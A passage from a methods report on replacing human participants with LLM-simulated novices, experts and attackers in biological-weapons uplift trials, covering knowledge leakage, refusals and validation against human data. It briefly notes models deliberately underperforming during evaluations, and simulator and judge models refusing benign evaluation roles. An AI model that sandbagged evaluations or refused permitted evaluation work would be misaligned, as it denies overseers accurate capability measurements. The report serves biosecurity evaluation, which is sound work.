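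HACHIMI-II's final check comes closer to judging knowledge, because it compares each reply with what the system predicted the student could do. The check is only as good as that prediction. Xu and colleagues' work gives some idea of how often a judging model errs even when given the learner's profile. At least three of their four LLM judges agreed in 86% of cases. People who reviewed about 200 of those cases agreed with the judges in 81% of them.

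An error rate near one in five might be tolerable for spotting bad transcripts, but it is less tolerable for a filter that acts on every turn, because rejecting good questions and passing bad ones both change the advice the novice receives. In biology, the judge would have to decide whether a person with no training could have thought of a question. Without transcripts of such people, it would have to rely on the same general picture of a novice as the simulator. With real transcripts, the designer could measure both kinds of mistake by mixing novices' messages with experts' and checking which ones the judge accepts.

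### Using a weaker or older model

A small or old model is an obvious choice for a simulated novice because it has less biological knowledge to leak. The evidence for this choice is mixed because weaker models also tend to be worse at following instructions.

In the reading test, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.958 when playing a child, so using an older, smaller model did not solve the problem on such easy material. With the four-fact limit, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the pupils' average most closely, ahead of the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash. Zhang found that the smallest model in one family leaked 13.9 points and one about eleven times its size leaked 82.7, though the small one may have failed to understand the foreign speech. The strongest proprietary models leaked least of all. Xu and colleagues likewise found that more capable models generally departed less from their pupils' profiles.

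A weak simulator may have less knowledge and less control over its behavior. It may also be worse than a novice at reasoning with shapes and patterns, which predicted success at cell culture in the Active Site trial. A model weak enough to lack the biology knowledge could also be too weak to follow a long procedure, search for a supplier's manual or detect that two sources disagree. Its low score would then resemble a novice's, but because of these general weaknesses rather than missing biology knowledge.

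A designer can look for a model that scores about as low as human novices on the biology task when both have only the internet, and about as high as they do on reading and reasoning tests outside biology. Such a model may not exist. Using an old model makes results from different years easier to compare, because its knowledge stays the same while the models under test improve.

### Removing the biology from the model

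Machine unlearning addresses the problem in the model itself, through further training that suppresses chosen knowledge. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried it on a seven-billion-parameter model with multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They trained the model to give plausible wrong answers on selected topics and to keep its original answers on everything else. Accuracy on the test questions fell from about 85% to around 75% when they used 10% of the questions on the selected topics for unlearning, and to below 50% when they used 40% or more.

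The designer can thus set the level of ignorance, which no instruction has done reliably. But a model that has learned to prefer wrong answers may be confidently wrong where a novice who never knew the right ones would be unsure, and it may ask for help less often. Song and colleagues also had a capable model rewrite the simulated student's replies to sound natural. They told it to keep the meaning, but a knowledgeable model could still correct the novice's mistakes at a step like this.

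These results do not show that the method works for biology. Python is a small and well-defined subject whose basics can be covered in a few hundred questions, but the biology in an uplift trial overlaps with school science, medicine and cooking. The designer would have to remove enough knowledge that the simulator no longer has the answers, while keeping what ordinary adults know, such as that bacteria exist. To judge how much to remove, the designer would need real novices' scores on each topic.

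A developer could instead leave the relevant biology out of the training data. Such a model would have no suppressed knowledge to recover, which makes it the most natural candidate for a simulated novice, but no published study appears to have used one in that role. The model would also need internet access in an uplift trial, so it could look up whatever its developer had left out.

### Learning over eight weeks

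A simulated novice that starts out ignorant still has to learn at a believable speed. Active Site's novices learned through weeks of trial and error, whereas a model can take in a textbook chapter in seconds and use all of it immediately.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated pupils learn for the right reasons. Each pupil had given a wrong answer that came from a known misconception. A teacher then explained that misconception, or explained a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues call the share of pupils who switched to the right answer F_T after the targeted explanation, F_M after the mistaken one and F_G after the bare correction. Their measure of believable learning is:

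SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A pupil scores near 1 if it changes only when the teacher addresses the real problem, and near 0 if it changes after any correction. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.10, with the three shares at 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73. Qwen3-4B scored 0.01, with shares of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. Seven models behaved similarly, apparently because they used their own knowledge to solve the problem again as soon as somebody told them they were wrong.

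Do and colleagues gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the role harder to maintain. They also assume that a real pupil would not recover after hearing only "that's wrong". Some pupils would surely find a careless slip, but it is hard to believe that 92% of children with a real misconception would recover. In an uplift trial, a simulated novice of this kind would correct its own mistakes after vague or wrong advice, and the designer would credit the model under test.

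Training raised the score by as much as 0.56. But GPT-4o-mini generated the training examples by following the researchers' rule for how a pupil should respond. The simulators learned that rule, and nobody knows how closely real learners follow it. A biology version would need data on how often novices change their minds after good advice, after bad advice, and after being told only to "check your setup".

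A different weakness of relearning after unlearning is that knowledge that training has only suppressed may come back faster than a person could learn it for the first time. When Song and colleagues retrained their model on an AI coach's explanations, it recovered part of what it had lost, and the recovery was less complete when they had removed more. They did not compare the speed of relearning with that of human learners.

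Forgetting is just as hard to reproduce. In Zhang's scenes, models still used the hidden fact at rates of 51 to 71 points after four unrelated exchanges, because it remained in their input. Yang and colleagues simulate a single update after one piece of guidance and leave learning and forgetting over many sessions to future work.

For a simulation lasting weeks, a designer could keep a written record of what the novice has learned. Entries would come only from material the simulated novice had read, and a program would delete some between sessions to simulate forgetting. A third-person predictor would then work from the record each day. The designer would have to decide how much a novice learns from an evening's reading and how much they forget by the following week. To base those rates on evidence, researchers would need to ask real novices the same questions at the start, middle and end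 of a trial. Chat transcripts alone wouldn't be enough, because people rarely mention what they have forgotten.

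## Simulating experts and malicious users, and the hazardous knowledge this requires

A simulated expert needs the biological expertise that a simulated novice must lack. In a trial about biological weapons, that expertise is hazardous, and so is a model that will use it freely. Simulating a malicious user also requires a model that will pursue a harmful goal, which developers train their models not to do.

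### Whether experts matter more than novices

The main reason to test experts first is that they can probably exploit a more capable model before novices can, because they know what to ask and can tell good advice from bad. A warning based on novices' success would then come late. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory. The cult's biological attacks failed, which suggests that its members lacked particular skills or facts, and a model can supply those more easily than a whole education.

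The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if able. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. If a model raised novices' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 0.3 expected successes, whereas making every expert certain to succeed would add at most 0.2. The calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and that their attacks would be equally deadly, and nobody knows whether either is true. It also doesn't address the argument about timing, because experts could be the first to benefit even if novices became the larger danger.

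Specialists may also have less to gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The second group may be more worrying, and it is hard to simulate because the simulator would need expertise in one field and ignorance of the next, so competence leakage is a problem here too. A specialist's gain in speed is also hard to simulate, because an agent works much faster than a person.

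Human trials with experts are hard to run because qualified people are scarce and differ so much from one another. If a researcher with three years' experience is assigned to one arm and a professor with twenty to the other, a small trial may measure the difference between them rather than the model's effect. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each expert's performance with and without the model. Each expert does two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and half of them use the model first. The organisers then need pairs of equally difficult tasks. A simulated expert can do the same task twice, because the designer can erase its memory in between.

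### Comparing two copies of the same knowledge

Models with expert knowledge are easy to find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 scored above 31%, which is itself higher than the median expert's score on questions in their own field. Beam scored highest, at 61%, and four other models were within a percentage point of it.

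Suppose Beam is the model under test and one of those four, scoring 60%, simulates the expert. The simulator can learn only the answers that Beam gets right and the simulator gets wrong. That could be as few as one answer in 100, if the two models get almost exactly the same questions right, and at most 40. A human expert who scored 31% would have at least 30 answers to learn. Models trained on similar text probably get many of the same questions right, so a simulated trial could find almost no uplift from a model that would nearly double a real expert's score.

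Shared knowledge also distorts the simulated expert's other job, catching mistakes. A simulator that shares the tested model's error will accept it, and one that has the right answer may object more often than a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies to a chatbot with replies a GPT-based simulator wrote at the same point in the conversation. When the chatbot had challenged the user's position, the simulator disputed 49% of the challenges judged wrong, while real users disputed 24%. For challenges judged correct, the rates were 21% and 19%. An expert should object to errors more often than these ordinary users did, but the simulator's rate depends on its own knowledge, and there is no comparable data on experts to compare it with.

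Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a "people alone" condition. When a simulated expert replaces the person, that condition becomes the simulator working alone, and the condition that pairs people with AI becomes two models conferring. The pair might do better only because the task got a second attempt. A designer can check for this by letting the simulated expert in the comparison arm consult a copy of itself. If that raises its score as much as consulting the tested model does, the tested model has added nothing beyond what the copy would. This control isolates what the tested model adds to the simulator, which may still differ from what it would add to a person.

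If a simulated expert completes a dangerous task in the comparison arm, an AI agent has done the work without a human expert, which matters more than the uplift figure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents already outperform the median expert on some computer-based tasks, including designing DNA fragments. On such tasks, an evaluator would learn more from the agent's standalone score than from asking it to play a biologist.

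### When the simulator won't play the attacker

Developers already simulate malicious users when testing how models behave. In Anthropic's auditing tool *Petri* (2025), one model invents the scenario and plays the user, a second responds, and a third scores the transcript. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri tests whether a model will cooperate with misuse, among other behaviours, but an uplift trial has to measure whether that cooperation makes anyone more capable.

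Its developers' experience is still useful. Early versions of the simulated user often gave up after the first refusal, and others badgered the tested model into misbehaving. In roughly 10% of transcripts where Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user, it mistook itself for the model being tested. Anthropic also warns that the simulating model may be unable to handle scenarios that require specialised knowledge, which is a serious limit for a virology trial.

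A model can accept a malicious role and still play it badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, told models that they were expert actors and asked them to play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains. Other models scored how well each performance fitted the character, starting at 5 points and deducting for inconsistencies. The average fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, and most of the drop was between flawed but decent characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). Models often played schemers as bullies who shouted threats. Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked among the best models for general conversation, came sixteenth of 18 at playing villains.

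Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which fits the pattern but may not be the whole explanation. Their figures show larger deductions for loyal characters than for manipulative ones at every moral level where both appear, and safety training does not discourage loyalty. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gives their explanation some support. It studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Agents told to be greedy chose greedy strategies, but their results fell short of the role, which the paper tentatively attributes to training for cooperation. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) raises the general concern that developers optimise models to be more helpful, honest and harmless than people are.

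In an uplift trial, a simulated attacker that is too mild might ask only for general background, or abandon the plan when a person would have persisted. One that is too overtly malicious would announce its purpose and draw a refusal that a more discreet person would avoid. Either way, the trial would record low uplift because the simulator portrayed the attacker unrealistically.

Outright refusal is easier to notice, if someone checks for it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding agents under three conditions. When the simulated user had to test whether an agent would follow harmful instructions, calls to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in that role, were flagged as a cybersecurity risk in two of the conditions but not in the third. The researchers dropped that model from the analysis of harmful instructions, which removed two of their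 four pairs of models. They also replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. In another run, the simulated user sent its commands in the wrong format, so the judge had no audit to read and the run received the lowest possible score, which on that scale means that the tested model behaved well.

Refusals are particularly damaging to an uplift trial when their rate differs between arms. Suppose simulated attackers would succeed 10% of the time in the internet-only arm and 20% of the time in the AI arm, where they can also use the model under test. If the simulator refuses half of all runs in both arms, the observed rates fall to 5% and 10%. The risk ratio is still 2, but the difference has halved. However, the simulator may refuse more often in the AI arm, because the tested model's replies expose it to dangerous material. If it refuses 20% of runs in the internet-only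 arm and 60% in the AI arm, both observed rates are 8% and the trial measures no uplift.

Leaving out the refused runs corrects the figures only if those runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. This is doubtful, since the most useful dangerous advice is also the most likely to trigger a refusal. The designer should report results with and without the refused runs, give the refusal rate for each arm, and treat the trial as inconclusive if the rates are high or differ widely between arms.

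### Finding out which model refused

The full record of a run usually shows where the run went wrong, which a final score doesn't. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work with people through a computer's command line, keeps a permanent log of everything the simulated user does. A separate judge checks that log for refusals, leaked information and departures from the script, without scoring the tested agent at the same time. In 98.0% of the runs it checked, the judge found no active departure by the simulated user that affected the evaluation. A simulated attacker would probably do worse, because its script conflicts with its training. The following table applies the same separation between checking the simulated user and scoring the agent to an uplift trial.

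| What went wrong | How to recognise it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator refused the role or the task | The refusal is in the simulator's own turn, often before it has asked anything | A failed measurement, not a failed attack |
| The simulator stayed in role but held back | The tested model answered every question, but the questions were vague or stopped early. The same role works on a harmless task. | A failed measurement |
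| A provider's filter blocked a message | An error or an empty reply, which the log must trace to one of the two models | A failed measurement if the filter belongs to the simulator, and a result if it belongs to the tested model |
| The tested model refused | The refusal is in its turn, and it also refuses when a person sends the same question | A result, if the trial includes the model's safeguards |
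| The grading model refused | The participant handed in a plan, but it has no score | A plan for a specialist to grade |

The problem in the second row is the hardest to detect because it produces no refusals. A designer can check for it by having a specialist write a fixed set of questions and sending them directly to the tested model. If the replies are much more useful than those the simulator obtained, the simulator was limiting the results.

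Refusals also have to be defined the same way throughout. On one biology test, the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines to answer. On the benchmark introduced in *BioTIER* (2026), it also counts replies that offer only general background or safer alternatives. Under the broader definition, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests and Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. In the pre-release trial that compared them, novices using Beam averaged 0.4 points and those using Kimi K3 6.6. With ten people in each group, the gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, it could reflect Beam's refusals as much as any lack of knowledge. Later users of an open-weight model may be able to remove its refusals, so the two explanations imply different risks.

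Vaccaro and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform during an evaluation and so appear less capable than it is. This would affect both human and simulated trials.

### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

A trial often doesn't need anyone to play an attacker. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and did not ask the novices to imagine hurting anyone. A harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one is called a proxy task. An ordinary model can play the expert in such a task, because the role requires only general knowledge of laboratory biology and nothing in the task calls for a refusal.

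A proxy trial also gives the model under test no reason to refuse, so it measures how much the model can help when its safeguards do not intervene. The evaluator has to test the safeguards separately. A benchmark like BioTIER does part of this, but it sends only single requests, and a model that refuses a dangerous question may still comply in a longer conversation.

How well a proxy predicts the dangerous task is mostly unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating both tasks on 18 features, such as the expertise and materials they need, and combining the ratings into a similarity score S. The probability that the proxy is valid would then be:

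P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

Researchers would estimate β₀ and β₁ from pairs of tasks whose uplift they had measured. In a worked example with assumed values of 0.75 and 1.59, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 0.88. A similarity of zero still gives 0.68, so the example illustrates the method but can't justify trusting any particular proxy. The appendix also sets a low standard for validity, a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. The main text suggests a stricter test.

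A more basic difficulty is that estimating β₀ and β₁ requires uplift results for the dangerous tasks, and the proxy is meant to avoid the need for those results. Researchers could fit the formula to pairs of harmless tasks and extrapolate, but a dangerous project may fail at steps that no harmless task contains, such as obtaining controlled materials in secret or handling a pathogen's peculiarities. A simulator without hazardous expertise can do nearly all the work on the proxy, but only specialists who know the dangerous task can judge whether the missing steps are the ones that stop real attackers.

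### Handling the transcripts and judging the plans

A simulated trial can produce a much larger amount of dangerous text than a human one. In the Beam trial, one of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined total. If one simulated user in ten did as well, a run of 1,000 users would leave the evaluator with 100 plans of that quality, each with a transcript showing how to obtain it. Proxy tasks reduce the danger but do not remove it, since a detailed record of which advice worked on a harmless virus could help someone working with a harmful one.

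Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to offer access-controlled repositories and to review a study's methods before data collection begins. Simulations need further precautions because every message to a commercial model passes through its provider's servers. A trial that uses different companies' models as simulator, tested model and judge sends its most sensitive text to all of those companies. Evaluators can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own isolated computers. They can also publish success rates, refusal rates and broad categories of error without quoting the conversations.

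Even the scoring guide can be hazardous, because a complete list of what a good plan contains gives a reader most of the plan. For the Beam trial, specialists wrote a guide with 14 weighted items and deliberately left out several key items. This makes the guide safer to circulate, but a plan could earn full marks and still lack something essential. If a designer used such scores to compare a simulation with human results, the simulation could match the human results on the listed items but differ on the missing ones.

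The designer also cannot leave the grading to other models. In one of Beam's computer-based tests, a jury of three LLMs gave little or no credit to methods that were not in the grading guide. Those methods may well have been wrong, but a real expert is the participant most likely to find a correct method that the guide omits. LLM graders can sort hundreds of simulated plans, but specialists should then read every high-scoring plan and a random sample of the low-scoring ones.

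Zhang and colleagues write that even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate what LLMs produce. With a proxy task, a laboratory can also check a plan by safely carrying it out to see whether it works, which it can't do with a dangerous task.

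## Checking simulated participants against real people

Running the same trial with simulated and real participants would show whether the two behave alike, but nobody appears to have done this for biological uplift. The closest test comes from a medical trial in which participants, as in an uplift trial, had to use a model's advice to solve a problem. Researchers repeated that randomised trial with simulated patients and got a much more favourable result than real people had produced. Simulations have done far better at predicting how people answer surveys, but surveys are less like uplift trials.

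### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in written medical scenarios. In one of the ten scenarios, a student develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

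Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website. This group corresponds to the internet-only arm of an uplift trial.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model. The participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

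The first loss came largely from what people told the model. Users began with an incomplete description in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, and added to it later in only seven of those. Two people described nearly the same headache to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

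The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, which implies that just under half of the control group's answers were correct. On this measure, access to a model reduced people's performance by about 13 percentage points. Model access made no significant difference to the course of action they chose. Participants had no real symptoms and received £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than a sick person or a determined attacker would.

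### The same trial with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It held ten conversations for each combination of scenario and tested model, 300 in all.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
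| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models did alone, so talking to a patient did not seem to reduce accuracy. Accuracy in naming conditions did fall in the simulation, but by little more than half as much as it fell among people.

Bean and colleagues did not simulate the control group, so their simulation gives no uplift figure. If a designer had compared the simulated patients with the human control group, models would have appeared to improve performance by about 13 points. Models actually lowered real participants' performance by about the same amount.

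The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The paper gives a margin of error of 5.6 points for their average of 57.3%, but this treats the 300 conversations as independent. If the ten near-identical conversations in each combination count as one observation, the margin is closer to 18 points.

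A simulation with the wrong average could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. There was some sign of this for choosing the course of action. With GPT-4o as the tested model, the regression slope was 0.33 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.58), so people scored about 33 percentage points higher on scenarios where every simulated patient was right than on those where every one was wrong. The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20, with intervals that reached zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative, though with wide intervals. These are stronger evidence against the simulation than the shallow slopes for the course of action, because simulated scores that jump between 0% and 100% will produce a shallow slope even if they rank the scenarios perfectly.

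The trial tested a crude simulator, whose prompt ruled out medical knowledge in a single sentence and did not specify which mistakes to make. None of the more elaborate methods for building a simulated novice appears to have been tested this way. The models also date from 2024, and no replication with newer ones appears to have been published by late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asked more questions might recover some of the information that people left out.

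The researchers have published the conversations and code from this trial, so a designer could try a new simulator on it before paying for a biology trial. This would be useful as practice, but it wouldn't properly test the simulator, because recent models may have been trained on the results.

### Simulated customers and privacy decisions

A simulation can look accurate on average and still be wrong in detail. In *Lost in Simulation*, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o shopping agent to change or return orders. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

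The five-point gap conceals much larger ones. On the tasks that the agent never completed for simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On those it completed for 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The researchers averaged the gaps without letting errors in opposite directions cancel out:

average gap = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human attempts at difficulty level i. The result was 15.1 points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably reflects how the researchers chose them, since they ran each task only five times. A task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time. This selection effect would not explain the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks.

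The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Active Site recruited its novices around Boston, and a simulation that matched them might be much less accurate for novices elsewhere.

Simulated and real customers wrote messages of similar length and took a similar number of turns, but their conversations failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations from each group. With real customers, the user was to blame in 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone in 24.5%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A similar error in an uplift trial would lead a developer to blame the model for failures that came from how people used it.

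Privacy decisions are a useful comparison because people often make them hastily and against their stated views. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 earlier human studies. Average scores for the twelve models ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. Some simulations scored above 95 on individual tests of behaviour when the prompt told the model to reason imperfectly and weigh privacy against convenience.

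Those high scores are less impressive than they look. For behaviour, the researchers divide the rate in one condition by the rate in the other, to get a ratio r. When r is between 1 and 100, the score is:

score = 50 + 50 × (ln r ÷ ln 100)

This formula does not include the size of the human effect. A simulation with no effect scores 50, and one that exactly reproduced a doubling seen in people would score only 57.5. To score above 95, a simulation must produce a ratio above 63. The behaviour score therefore rewards a strong effect in the right direction, but an uplift trial needs the simulated effect to be the right size.

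*HumanStudy-Bench* compares the effect sizes of simulated and real participants in twelve classic psychology and economics studies. Its score is the product of two numbers. The first measures whether the simulated effects are large and small in the same places as the human effects, and the second measures whether their average size and spread are about right. The best simulated participants scored 0.265. Even a perfect human replication would score only about 0.93, because the original studies contain some chance variation.

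Some simulations had nearly the right overall scale, but none scored above 0.31 for the pattern. In a biological uplift trial, a simulation with this fault might correctly predict the average uplift across five tasks but be wrong about which task the model being tested makes easier. Giving simulated participants the age, sex and occupation of the original participants improved agreement on whether an effect existed for nine of ten models. Adding a life story did not reliably improve it further. Mixing ten different models made agreement worse, so a designer cannot create realistic variety just by using several simulators.

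### Where simulation has worked

Simulated participants have matched real people best in survey experiments, in which people read a message and then report an opinion or intention. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects in total. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of invented Americans and predicted each effect by comparing its answers between conditions, as a simulated uplift trial would compare its two arms. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

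The simulations' accuracy doesn't seem to come from memorized results. Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* reports that GPT-4 was equally accurate on experiments published after its training. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for unpublished studies and for simulations run on open-weight models.

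The predicted effects were consistently too large, by a factor of about two according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz. Correlation doesn't detect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Human forecasters overestimated the effects in the same way. The AI predictions were less accurate for a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though their accuracy was still comparable to that of experts.

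Training can improve such simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. This is encouraging for simulated novices, but no comparable collection of biology trials exists to train them on.

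Simulations that predict groups well do not predict individuals equally well. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Sujata Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins, simulations of particular people, did not reproduce those people's views.

### Why skilled performance is harder to predict

A survey about climate policy has no right answers, so extra knowledge can't inflate a simulator's score. In an uplift trial, any biology the simulator knows can directly help it succeed at the task. The same model could therefore be good at predicting opinions but poor at simulating a novice.

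Models are also trained on a lot of text about what people think, including the results of many polls. Much less of their training text describes how untrained people misread a protocol or give up on a correct answer. The simulator has to infer these failures from descriptions written mostly by people who know the subject.

The survey experiments were also simpler because everyone in a condition read the same fixed message and answered soon afterwards. In an uplift trial, each answer from the tested model depends on the previous question, so an unrealistic question early on changes the help the simulated participant gets for the rest of the task. The tested model is also new, whereas survey messages mostly deal with familiar subjects.

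Some direct evidence indicates that behaviour is harder to predict than opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared how closely simulated answers resembled human ones with how accurately they predicted the effects of an intervention. Realism and accuracy were only weakly related, and choosing models or prompts for their realism sometimes made the predictions less accurate. The mismatch was larger for behaviour, apparently because the models predicted what people would do from what people say they think.

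Asking whether simulated participants seem human is not enough to validate them. In *VeriSim* (2026), human evaluators gave simulated patients an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. Evaluators can use such ratings to identify obviously artificial patients, but the ratings don't show that real patients would have succeeded or failed in the same cases.

### A procedure for validation

Before building the simulation, a designer should settle the human trial's population, tasks, time limits, success criteria and analysis, as well as the exact version and safeguards of the model under test. The simulated participants then do the same trial. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to keep the two trials the same. Its software turns a study into a program that shows participants information and asks them questions. The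 software keeps the simulated participants separate from the study, so a designer can change the simulator without accidentally changing the trial.

The software also lets a designer question a simulated participant without adding the question to its memory, so the designer could collect a simulated novice's best guess every half hour without influencing its later work. Real novices will remember being asked, so the designer should question them at the same intervals in the human trial and check whether the questions change the result.

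Neither the people who build the simulator nor the model it uses must have access to the human results. The builders can tune the simulator on an earlier trial or on a separate group of participants. They must also use a model whose training ended before the results were published, and block web pages that report them. Stanford's account notes that newer models are harder to test because their training may include published results, and suggests an archive of unpublished studies. In biology, the simplest solution is to run the simulation while the human trial is under way and deposit its predictions with a third party.

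*HumanStudy-Bench* found that models recognised most of the classic studies but still failed to reproduce their results, so prior exposure doesn't guarantee a match. But if a simulator does match results that may be in its training data, the designer can't tell whether it simulated the participants or reproduced the published results from that data.

Once the human results are available, the designer compares the success rate in each arm and then the difference between the arms. The precision of this comparison depends on the human trial. With n people per arm, the 95% margin of error for human uplift is approximately:

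1.96 × √[(p_AI(1 − p_AI) + p_net(1 − p_net)) ÷ n]

If 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, a trial with 75 people per arm measures the uplift to within about 11 percentage points. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 385 people per arm. Running thousands more simulated participants doesn't reduce this margin of error, because the uncertainty comes from the human result.

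For the same reason, "no significant difference between the simulation and the people" is a poor test. A smaller human trial makes it easier to pass. The designer should instead decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, and accept the simulation only if the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. If the interval is too wide, the result is inconclusive.

To compare the spread, each simulated participant should do several tasks, to show whether the same participants keep succeeding, as they did in the Active Site trial. The designer also compares the shares of simulated and human participants with very low and very high scores. Splitting the human participants into two random halves shows how closely two groups of real people of that size match, and a simulation can't be expected to match real people more closely than that.

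To compare errors, reviewers read a shuffled set of human and simulated transcripts without knowing which are which. They record whether the participant left out something important, the model gave bad advice, or the participant rejected good advice. Comparing only final scores could miss these differences. In the medical trial, for example, a simulated patient could match the human score by describing its symptoms very badly and then copying whatever answer the model gave. Using that simulated patient would exaggerate the benefit of a new model that asked better questions.

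The last step is to repeat the comparison on a new task and with a new model under test, without adjusting the simulator. It is best to change the task and the model one at a time first, because if both change at once and the simulation fails, the designer won't know which change was responsible.

### What should count as failure

The designer should write down the conditions for failure before seeing any human results. The following table gives a reasonable set.

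| What is compared | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Success rate in each arm | Either simulated rate differs from the human one by more than the agreed limit, even if the uplift is right. |
| Uplift | The difference between arms is outside the limit, or the simulation shows a gain where people clearly showed a loss. |
| Spread | Simulated participants nearly all succeed or fail together, or far too few reach the level of concern. |
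| Types of error | Simulated participants mostly fail at a different point from people. |
| Simpler predictions | The standalone score, a panel of forecasters or the previous human trial comes closer to the result. |
| Repetition | The simulator needs new settings to match the second task or the second model. |

The limits on acceptable error can differ by direction. A developer might tolerate a simulation that overstates uplift by 10 points but reject one that understates it by 5, because understating uplift could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

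Bean and colleagues' simulated patients would fail on level and spread. GPT-4's survey predictions would do well against simpler predictions but fail on effect size, unless the researchers had first used other human data to correct for GPT-4's exaggeration of the effects.

A designer can revise a simulator that fails, but must then test it against human results that weren't used before, because the earlier results influenced the revision. So few biological uplift trials exist that a designer could run out of unused results after a few attempts.

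### Why a match may not carry over to the next model

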